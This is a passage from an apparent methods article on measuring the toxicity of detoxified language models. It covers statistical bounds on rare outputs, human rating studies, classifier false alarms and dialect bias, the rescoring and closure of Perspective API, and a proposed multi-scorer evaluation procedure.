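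|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.7% | 47,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

If toxicity depends mainly on the prompt, sampling 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts gives fewer than 25,000 independent outputs. In the extreme case, where each prompt's continuations are either all toxic or all non-toxic, the test has only 1,000 independent observations.

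Drug safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 200 of 10,000 outputs mention a particular minority and none of them is toxic, up to 1.5% of such outputs could still be toxic, even though the upper limit for all outputs is 0.03%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical trials, adds that a count of zero means little unless readers know how thoroughly the researchers looked. In a toxicity test, that thoroughness depends on the classifier. In *Why So Toxic?*, toxic-bert flagged 65% of the sentences that people called toxic. At that detection rate, if none of n outputs is flagged, the upper limit on the rate of toxic outputs is 3/(0.65n), or about 4.6/n. If a second classifier also catches 65% and its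 misses are independent of the first's, the pair catches about 88% and the limit falls to 3.4/n, but the limit stays at 4.6/n if both miss exactly the same texts.

This benefit is modest compared with that of testing more outputs, but that assumes every kind of toxic text is equally easy to detect. If the first classifier never detects a certain kind, its count of zero puts no upper limit on how often that kind occurs, however large n is. If a second classifier can detect half of those texts and also flags none, the limit is 6/n. When a classifier does flag a few outputs, they also need checking, since many may be false alarms if the true rate is low.

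Some methods can estimate rates that are too low for ordinary sampling to measure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for favouring them. If the search makes an input 100 times as common as usual, each appearance counts as one-hundredth of an appearance. On small language models, this gave better estimates than ordinary sampling. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts to predict the risk when the model is used on a much larger scale.

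Applied to toxicity, either method would need a scorer to identify toxic outputs. Searching for inputs that raise a classifier's score optimises against that classifier, so the search may find its strangest false alarms instead of the model's worst behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability. Rescoring the search results with an independent scorer could remove some of the false alarms. Finding toxic outputs that the first classifier rates as safe would still require a separate search using the independent scorer.

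## What do human readers find in the outputs?

Human readers can check a detoxified model without a classifier, so they can catch errors that two classifiers share. A 2021 study by Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind is still one of the most detailed human studies.

### How DeepMind's raters judged the text

Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations from each model, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each one. The raters saw the prompt but judged only what the model had added to it. For example, if the prompt is that poor people don't deserve to live, the continuation "in nice houses" is toxic because it completes a toxic statement, but "in squalor" is not. Perspective treats toxicity as a property of isolated text, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so it would not flag "in nice houses" on its own.

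The raters used Perspective's labels. Welbl and colleagues dropped the "Not Sure" ratings, about 1% of the total, then counted "Toxic" and "Very Toxic" as 1 and "Not Toxic" as 0 and averaged the results.

A random sample of a detoxified model's output would contain very few texts with high toxicity scores. The researchers therefore took 35% of the texts from the lowest quarter of Perspective's score range, 35% from the next quarter and 15% from each of the top two, and later weighted the ratings to correct for this selection. If 1% of a model's outputs fall in the top quarter but make up 15% of the sample, each rating from that quarter counts for only a fifteenth as much as it would unweighted. Ratings from the lowest quarter count for more. About 105 texts there might represent 95% of the output, so a single toxic text among them would raise the estimated toxicity rate by 0.9 percentage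 points.

The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters, is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The raters' agreement score was 0.49 for the standard model's text and 0.48 overall, so they disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance.

### Less toxicity, but more false alarms

Human raters' average toxicity scores fell as Perspective's did, and the two sets of scores put the models in nearly the same order. Detoxification therefore worked by human standards, even where Perspective had filtered the training data. Raters also found the detoxified text about as comprehensible and grammatical as the original, so the models had not become less toxic by writing nonsense. However, Welbl and colleagues had removed PPLM's most repetitive outputs beforehand.

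The highest Perspective scores became much less reliable as detoxification got stronger. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic texts than expected from the scores, and after the strongest methods, most of these texts were false alarms. For example, a description of a beer scored 0.90, an advertisement for double bass lessons scored 0.95, and a review of a music app called "Idiot B+" scored 0.81, probably because of the word "Idiot".

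Identity terms were another source of false alarms. Among outputs that scored above 0.5, the share containing the word "gay" rose from 4.1% for the standard model to 30.2% under the strictest data filter, and the share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. But a high-scoring output that contains one of these words isn't necessarily a false alarm. When one author checked 50 random continuations, 16 were false alarms, 17 were toxic and 17 were unclear.

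Welbl and colleagues also measured how well each classifier's scores matched the human ratings. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. BERT is the classifier they trained on Civil Comments.

| Change to the standard model | Classifier used for it | BERT and people | Perspective and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | Perspective | 0.46 | 0.38 |
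| Training data filtered at 0.1 | Perspective | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | Perspective | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Output filtered | BERT | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| PPLM | Small classifier trained on Wikipedia comments | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Data filtered at 0.05, output filtered | Perspective and BERT | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| All three methods | All three | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The held-out classifier did not always match human ratings better than the classifier used for detoxification. The results for filtered training data fit the idea that a classifier is unreliable for evaluating a model it helped train. Under the strictest filter, Perspective's correlation with human ratings dropped from 0.49 to 0.30, while BERT's hardly changed. But when BERT was used to filter the model's outputs, its correlation stayed high and Perspective's fell.

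BERT's scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than Perspective's did in seven of the table's eight rows, but the comparison may be unfair. The raters saw texts selected by their Perspective scores, so the sample contains an unusually large number of Perspective's false alarms. With 300 texts, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, which makes the smaller differences in the table unreliable.

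The correlations are even less stable within a narrow range of scores. Among continuations scoring above 0.75, Perspective's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.65 to 0.13 after the strictest data filtering when the prompts were toxic. For non-toxic prompts, it went from −0.11 to −0.33, so higher Perspective scores went with lower human toxicity ratings. But the sampling plan allowed only about 45 texts per model in this range, divided between the two kinds of prompt.

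On toxic prompts, Perspective also agreed poorly with the raters when continuations were shorter than 50 words. The raters read continuations of up to 100 tokens, but the standard benchmark uses 20, so agreement on the benchmark's own texts may be worse than in the table.

### Why false alarms take over

After detoxification, false alarms can make up most of the outputs a classifier flags, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 80% of toxic outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the effect of cutting the share of toxic outputs from 5% to 0.1%.

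| Per 100,000 outputs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 5,000 | 100 |
| Toxic and flagged | 4,000 | 80 |
| Harmless but flagged | 950 | 999 |
| All flagged | 4,950 | 1,079 |
| Share of flagged outputs that are toxic | 81% | 7% |

After detoxification, most flagged outputs are harmless because so few toxic ones remain. A high proportion of false alarms can therefore be a sign that detoxification worked, and does not prove that the model has exploited the classifier.

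The example also shows how classifier error can hide a real improvement. Toxic outputs fell 50-fold, but flagged outputs fell only about 4.6-fold. Once false alarms make up most of the flagged outputs, their number can hardly fall further unless the model stops writing the harmless text that triggers false alarms.

A second classifier can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose it has the same error rates and researchers count only the outputs that both classifiers flag. After detoxification, that leaves 64 toxic outputs and about 10 harmless ones, so 86% of the flagged outputs are toxic. The count of flagged outputs falls about 43-fold, close to the true 50-fold reduction in toxic outputs. However, this method misses 36% of toxic outputs, compared with 20% for one classifier. If the second classifier repeats all of the first one's errors, the toxic share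 of flagged outputs stays at 7%.

### Prompts in two dialects

Welbl and colleagues also prompted their models with tweets in African-American English and in "white-aligned" English, the dataset's name for language it associates with white users. Perspective scored the continuations of the African-American English tweets as toxic more often, both before and after detoxification, but the human raters did not rate them toxic more often.

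| Model and measure | African-American English prompts | White-aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, toxicity probability by Perspective | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Standard, average toxicity by people | 0.11 (standard error 0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Strictest data filter, toxicity probability by Perspective | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Strictest data filter, average toxicity by people | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

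The human sample was too small to establish that Perspective is biased, although Welbl and colleagues take the apparent bias as a warning against relying on automatic scores alone. People rated only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, so the difference of 0.01 for the standard model has a margin of error of about 0.09.

Toxicity probability also reflects the worst of 25 continuations, while the human figure averages over single continuations. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.59 would correspond to toxic shares of about 5.0% and 3.5%. That gap of 1.5 percentage points is far too small for the human study to have detected.

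Bias in Perspective is still a plausible explanation. Perspective scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets themselves above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the other tweets. This agrees with earlier research on dialect bias in toxicity classifiers. But the human ratings alone can't distinguish bias in the classifier from a small real difference in the models' output.

### Human preferences for Quark

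Quark is a useful case because it was both trained and evaluated with Perspective. Lu and colleagues asked people to compare its outputs with those of six other models. For each pairing, they sampled two outputs per model for each of 100 prompts, and three raters judged which output in each comparison was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

The table shows expected maximum toxicity, as scored by Perspective, on the RealToxicityPrompts test prompts. Quark scored 0.196. The other columns give the share of comparisons in which people found Quark less toxic, then the share in which they found the other model less toxic. In the remaining comparisons, they preferred neither.

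| Other model | Its score by Perspective | People's preference, RealToxicityPrompts | People's preference, story prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 0.21 to 0.07 | 0.18 to 0.06 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.20 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.08 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.12 to 0.12 | 0.16 to 0.10 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.15 to 0.06 | 0.16 to 0.11 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.14 to 0.10 | 0.16 to 0.07 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.12 to 0.12 | 0.15 to 0.08 |

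People rated Quark as less toxic than every other model on the story prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts, it tied with DAPT, which is GPT-2 with further training on non-toxic web text, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Lu and colleagues nonetheless write that people rated Quark as less toxic than every other model on both sets of prompts. Perspective also scored Quark and PPO closely, but it gave DAPT more than twice Quark's score, which makes the tie with DAPT more interesting.

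Perspective may still have been right about DAPT, because the raters compared single outputs, while Perspective's toxicity probability describes the worst of 25. That probability was 0.360 for DAPT and 0.035 for Quark. If every output from a model had the same independent risk, about 1.8% of DAPT's outputs and 0.14% of Quark's would be toxic. The raters made at most 200 comparisons with DAPT on each set of prompts, so they would have seen only three or four DAPT outputs that Perspective classified as toxic, and probably none from Quark. Prompts differ in risk, which would raise both percentages somewhat, but a test of this size could still easily miss the difference.

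By the same calculation, about 3% of GPT-2's outputs are toxic, yet raters expressed a preference in 28% of its comparisons with Quark, so they must often have been choosing between two texts that Perspective would score below 0.5. Their preference for Quark is good evidence that its typical output is milder than GPT-2's, but it does not confirm the 15-fold fall in toxicity probability, which depends on much rarer outputs.

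### Smaller and newer audits

Kwak, Kim and Hwang (*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space*, 2022) trained their model, ADLM, on Civil Comments and evaluated it with Perspective, which scored its output as less toxic than that of DExperts and GeDi. They then had 45 people rate the three models' continuations of 20 prompts (60 texts) for toxicity from 1 to 5. People also found ADLM's output the least toxic, with an average score of 2.24, and the difference was statistically significant. A score of 1 meant "not toxic at all" and 3 meant that the text felt toxic, so ADLM's output was not entirely harmless.

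Ratings from 45 people give a precise estimate of how toxic those texts are, but little information about what ADLM would write for other prompts. Kwak and colleagues also left the original GPT-2 out of the human comparison, so the ratings don't show how much toxicity fell.

A more recent audit does include the original model. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) detoxified Llama 3-8B by shifting the activations of a few attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. Averaged over three datasets, the model's Detoxify score fell 26%, from 0.341 to 0.254. Two people who didn't know which method had produced each text rated a sample of 60 generations, 20 per dataset. Their average toxicity rating fell 23%, from 0.240 to 0.184.

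The two percentages are very close, but the one from human ratings is uncertain. With 60 texts per method, the drop is only three or four fewer toxic texts, and the lead over an older steering method (0.203) is about one text. No whole number of toxic ratings out of 120 yes-or-no ratings gives the reported averages, so some ratings were probably dropped or weighted. The raters agreed on 87% of their toxicity labels, but because most texts were non-toxic, that means a kappa of only about 0.6.

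Human readers can also notice failures that a toxicity score misses. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that edit a model's weights to stop it from answering harmful requests. After strong editing, some models answered by repeating one word, such as "Car". Automatic classifiers usually label such answers safe. On 50 test requests, one editing method removed nearly all unsafe answers, but three of the edited models produced almost nothing except repetition. A person asked only whether the text was toxic would also accept these answers, which is why the raters in the other studies judged fluency as well.

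Agreement on average can hide disagreement about particular texts. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) studies a related task, in which a language model rewrites toxic sentences. For 60 sentences, 31 people compared a rewrite that changed only the harmful words with one that could change the whole sentence. Most people preferred the freer rewrite for 26 of the 30 milder sentences and the narrower one for 1. For the 30 stronger sentences, the counts were 13 and 14.

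GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, judging the same pairs, also chose the freer rewrites more often overall. People chose the narrower rewrites noticeably more often when the sentences were stronger, but neither model did. Park did not validate the division into milder and stronger sentences, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The result still shows that a scorer can match people's overall choice of method but differ from them on when that method works.

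### Limits of human labels

Some disagreement between raters comes from ambiguity in the question rather than carelessness. Welbl and colleagues found that their instructions left unclear whether neutral reports of crime, quoted insults, satire or rudeness towards Nazis counted as toxic. One continuation reported that people more than a kilometre away had heard a motorbike hit and kill a man. It received three ratings of non-toxic, two of toxic and two of unsure.

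Reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem, because their acceptability depends on who is speaking. The instructions did not ask raters to consider dialect or race. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and so shouldn't use such words by default, but they accept that this default would be wrong for some applications.

Human ratings are also not fully independent of Perspective. Welbl and colleagues adapted their rating instructions from the ones given to Perspective's raters, which makes the results easy to compare. But if those instructions leave out some kind of harm, the human raters may miss it, and so may both classifiers.

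Reading toxic text can harm annotators. In a survey during the DeepMind study, 30.2% of annotators said at some point that the task affected their well-being "much more" than similar work without toxic language, and another 32.1% said "a bit more". To protect them, Welbl and colleagues limited texts with Perspective scores above 0.5 to 30% of the total, which also limited how many high-scoring texts they could check.

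Having people rate a full benchmark run is too expensive. If a rating takes 20 seconds, three ratings for each of 2.5 million continuations would take more than 40,000 hours. At $15 an hour, roughly the minimum average pay that Lu and colleagues report, this would cost over $600,000 for one model. Larger human datasets exist for rewriting toxic sentences. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* draws on ratings of 16,600 pairs from 20 systems, but it tests how well systems rewrite a given sentence, not what a model writes unprompted.

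Small samples are most of a problem for text that classifiers score as harmless. In the DeepMind study, about 105 of the 300 texts for each model came from the lowest quarter of Perspective's range. Even if people had found none of those toxic, up to 2.9% of all outputs in that range could still have been toxic, and a second classifier with the same blind spots would miss them too.

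## How should the check be run once Perspective API has closed?

Jigsaw will keep Perspective API running until 31 December 2026. It stopped taking requests for access or higher quotas in February, and it offers no direct migration support. It says that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone toxicity tool has fallen.

Once Perspective API has closed, nobody will be able to use it to score new outputs from Quark or any other model trained on its scores, so the transfer ratio will be missing one of its two terms. Researchers also won't be able to add new models to old tables of Perspective results. Methods that query the API while generating text, such as TIDE, will need another scorer to work.

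### Old and new scores were already hard to compare

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, and the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023. They report a 49% fall, but these counts give 46%. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the score range fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

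Many of the largest score changes were corrections. A sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The newer version also raised some scores by detecting swear words inside longer words, which the older one had missed. The newer version was probably the better classifier, but its scores still can't be compared directly with the older version's.

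Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the old scores. HELM was only about six months old at the time. The share of toxic outputs changed for only 13 models, but 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 0.107 to 0.090, while the least toxic models barely moved.

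The rescoring could be done in three ways, and the choice affects the results:

1. Keep the published scores for both the prompts and the continuations.
2. Rescore the continuations but keep the old prompt scores, as HELM and many papers do.
3. Rescore both.

Models looked less toxic under the second than under the first, then more toxic again under the third, especially on toxic prompts. Prompt scores have this effect because researchers use them to sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic groups, and report the two groups separately.

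Suppose the toxic group has five prompts whose continuations average 0.8 and five whose continuations average 0.5, while the ten non-toxic prompts average 0.3. The group averages are 0.65 and 0.30. If rescoring moves the second five prompts to the non-toxic group, the averages rise to 0.80 and 0.37, although no continuation has changed.

Pozzobon and colleagues call the second way technically incorrect. But in a comparison of two models on the same prompts, the old groups do little harm as long as one version of the API scored all the continuations.

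The most worrying result concerns UDDIA, a detoxification method published only a few months earlier. Rescoring the same text lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 0.332 to 0.236, a 29% drop that could be mistaken for a respectable detoxification result. The UDDIA paper had also copied its baselines' scores from the older DExperts paper. When all the methods were scored with the same version of Perspective API, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had at publication.

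Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore other researchers' model outputs only because those researchers had released or shared them. The rescored data are public in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges* repository. After the closure, saved outputs will be more useful than saved scores, because any new classifier can score them.

### What the archive can replace

Hartmann and colleagues built their archive of 77 datasets by querying Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026. The datasets include RealToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and HateCheck. The API returned scores for 5.9 million of the 6.2 million texts, and most failures were in languages it doesn't support. Each record has scores for six attributes and the time of the query, which is used in place of a version number because Jigsaw never published one. The archive contains identifiers instead of texts, so users must fetch the original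 datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to use the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with downloadable weights. This seems right, since the archive can't score new model outputs. Researchers can still use it to see how a replacement's scores differ from Perspective's on the same texts.

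Someone could also train a copy of Perspective on its archived scores and use it to extend the old tables. The copy's scores for a new model would only estimate what Perspective would have returned. The copy would also learn Perspective's errors, so for a language model trained using Perspective's scores, it would be at best a closely related scorer rather than an independent one.

Before the end of December, researchers who still have API access and a model trained on Perspective can score outputs from the original and detoxified models within a few days of each other, and save the texts, scores and dates. This preserves the training scorer's half of the transfer ratio.

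### What a threshold means

Gehman and colleagues treated Perspective's score as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed rates of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated because the scaling assumed an even split of toxic and harmless texts. Both can be right, because a probability that is accurate for an evenly split set is too high for ordinary text, where toxicity is less common.

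Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective's scores with human labels on tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British election. They took 50 tweets from each 0.05 step of Perspective's range, 1,000 in all, and had five people label each one. They then fitted a curve to convert each score into the probability that most of the five would call the tweet toxic. A score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only about 0.2. On held-out tweets, recalibration reduced the Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities, from 0.25 to 0.06.

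The curve depends on who labels the tweets. The most lenient of the five labellers called 12 toxic and the strictest called 103. Recalibration gives the threshold a known meaning, but it doesn't change the order of the texts, so a classifier that ranks a friendly swear word above a veiled insult will still do so.

Researchers have usually borrowed thresholds rather than setting their own. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the customary range for Perspective. When a GitHub user asked whether Perspective's 0.7 would also suit Detoxify, someone replied that it was a good starting point to adjust for the use case. But a score of 0.7 can indicate different levels of toxicity on different classifiers, and even on the same classifier in different languages. Nogara and colleagues found that the median Perspective score of German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines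 fell from 0.132 to 0.012 after machine translation into English.

### A procedure

1. **Record the training scorer's data and exact version.** Without the data, readers can't tell which other scorers are related to it. A package number is not enough to identify the version. Hanu and Thewlis, in *Detoxify*, list a release from October 2026 that is a 13-kilobyte download, far too small to contain the models, which users download separately. They also replaced the "unbiased" model's weights in September 2021 with a version trained on both the 2018 and the 2019 competition data. A checksum, a short code computed from the weights file, settles which model did the scoring. For a closed scorer, the best substitute is the date plus a fixed set of texts to rescore each time, as Pozzobon and colleagues advise for benchmarks.

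2. **Choose one held-out scorer of the same construct and one of different descent.** For a model trained on Perspective, Detoxify could be the first, and the OLID classifier or an open-weight language model judge the second. The first checks for errors peculiar to the training scorer, and the second for errors that come from Jigsaw's ratings. Anyone who uses a judge should publish its settings and prompt.

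3. **Set the thresholds on a shared sample that people have labelled.** About 1,000 texts should do, since Vidgen and colleagues found that further labels added little precision by then. The texts should come from both models' outputs and cover every scorer's range, with weights to undo the uneven selection. Labelled web comments are a poor substitute: Gehman and colleagues' own judgements agreed with Perspective on 88% of web texts but only 80% of GPT-2's. A sensible threshold is the score at which half of the texts are toxic by majority vote. If a scorer never reaches that point, it is unsuitable. In Vidgen and colleagues' test, a hate speech classifier never got above a 0.4 chance, however high its score.

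4. **Score the original and the detoxified model on the same prompts, with the same settings, under every scorer.** The number of continuations matters too. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 per prompt for PPLM instead of the usual 25, because it was slow. With bell-curve scores, that lowers the average maximum from 1.97 to 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so PPLM had an advantage in expected maximum toxicity.

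5. **Report each score, the transfer ratio and an interval from resampling prompts.** To get the interval, draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as before, recompute the ratio, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Resampling single continuations would make it too narrow, because continuations of the same prompt tend to be alike.

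6. **Have people read a sample that includes outputs on which the scorers disagree.** At least one scorer is wrong about each of those texts, so they are the quickest way to learn why the scores differ. The sample also needs texts that no scorer flagged, because shared misses can only be there. Readers shouldn't see the scores or know which model wrote the text.

If Perspective was the training scorer and nobody saved its scores, the transfer ratio can't be calculated. Substituting Detoxify's score would give a ratio between two held-out scorers, not between a held-out scorer and the training scorer.

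### The procedure with invented numbers

A team detoxifies a model using an open classifier as the reward. The original and detoxified models each generate 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, or 25,000 outputs per model. Using the labelled sample, the team sets the thresholds at 0.62 for the training scorer, 0.71 for the related scorer and 0.45 for the unrelated one.

| Scorer | Flagged, original model | Flagged, detoxified model | Fall | Transfer ratio (95% interval) |
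|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 800 | 120 | 85% | – |
| Related | 700 | 140 | 80% | 0.94 (0.89 to 0.98) |
| Unrelated | 600 | 240 | 60% | 0.71 (0.62 to 0.79) |

If the team used only the related scorer, it would conclude that nearly all of the improvement was real. The unrelated scorer shows a smaller fall, which casts doubt on that conclusion, but the difference could come from an error that the other two scorers share or from the unrelated scorer defining toxicity differently. The team therefore has people read up to 200 outputs from each of three groups per model.

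| Group | Original: outputs | Toxic, of those read | Estimated toxic | Detoxified: outputs | Toxic, of those read | Estimated toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three scorers flag it | 400 | 160 of 200 | 320 | 50 | 35 of 50 | 35 |
| Scorers disagree | 600 | 80 of 200 | 240 | 250 | 100 of 200 | 125 |
| No scorer flags it | 24,000 | 1 of 200 | 120 | 24,700 | 1 of 200 | 124 |

The estimated number of toxic outputs falls by 58%, from 680 to 284. This is close to the unrelated scorer's figure and well short of the training scorer's, but the last row makes it very uncertain. One toxic text in 200 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.8%, which would mean the detoxified model produced nearly 700 toxic outputs that no scorer flagged. Among outputs that at least one scorer flagged, the fall is 71%, from 560 to 160, and this figure is much more certain. If the team can pay for more reading,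 it should spend the money on the unflagged texts. Reading 2,000 of them and finding 10 toxic would lower the upper limit to about 0.9%.

Having people label the texts on which the scorers disagree helps explain the gap between them. Suppose the unrelated scorer alone flagged 110 of the detoxified model's 250 texts. If people judge most of those 110 toxic, the model is still writing insults that its reward fails to penalize. If they judge most of them harmless, much of the gap comes from the unrelated scorer's false alarms.

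The labelling and reading cover 2,050 texts. At three ratings per text and 20 seconds per rating, the work takes about 34 hours and costs roughly $500 at $15 an hour.

### Fixing the choices in advance

More scorers also give a team more results to choose from. Three scorers, three thresholds and two metrics make 18 versions of the same result, and the team could publish the most flattering one. The threshold alone can change the result a lot when few texts score high. Vidgen and colleagues counted two toxic tweets to one candidate at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7.

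The team should decide how to run the check before scoring any outputs. It can publish a dated plan that lists the scorers and their versions, the prompts, the main metric and the rule for setting thresholds. The plan should also specify what happens if a scorer fails the calibration test, so that the team doesn't pick a replacement after seeing the results. The team should then report the results from every scorer in the plan, including those on which the model did badly.

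A team that reports a single scorer can still have tried several, and readers would not know. Naming the scorers in advance doesn't fully solve this, because a team can name two that are related to the training classifier and that it expects to give low toxicity scores. Releasing the model's outputs protects better against that, since other researchers can then score them with a classifier the team didn't choose.
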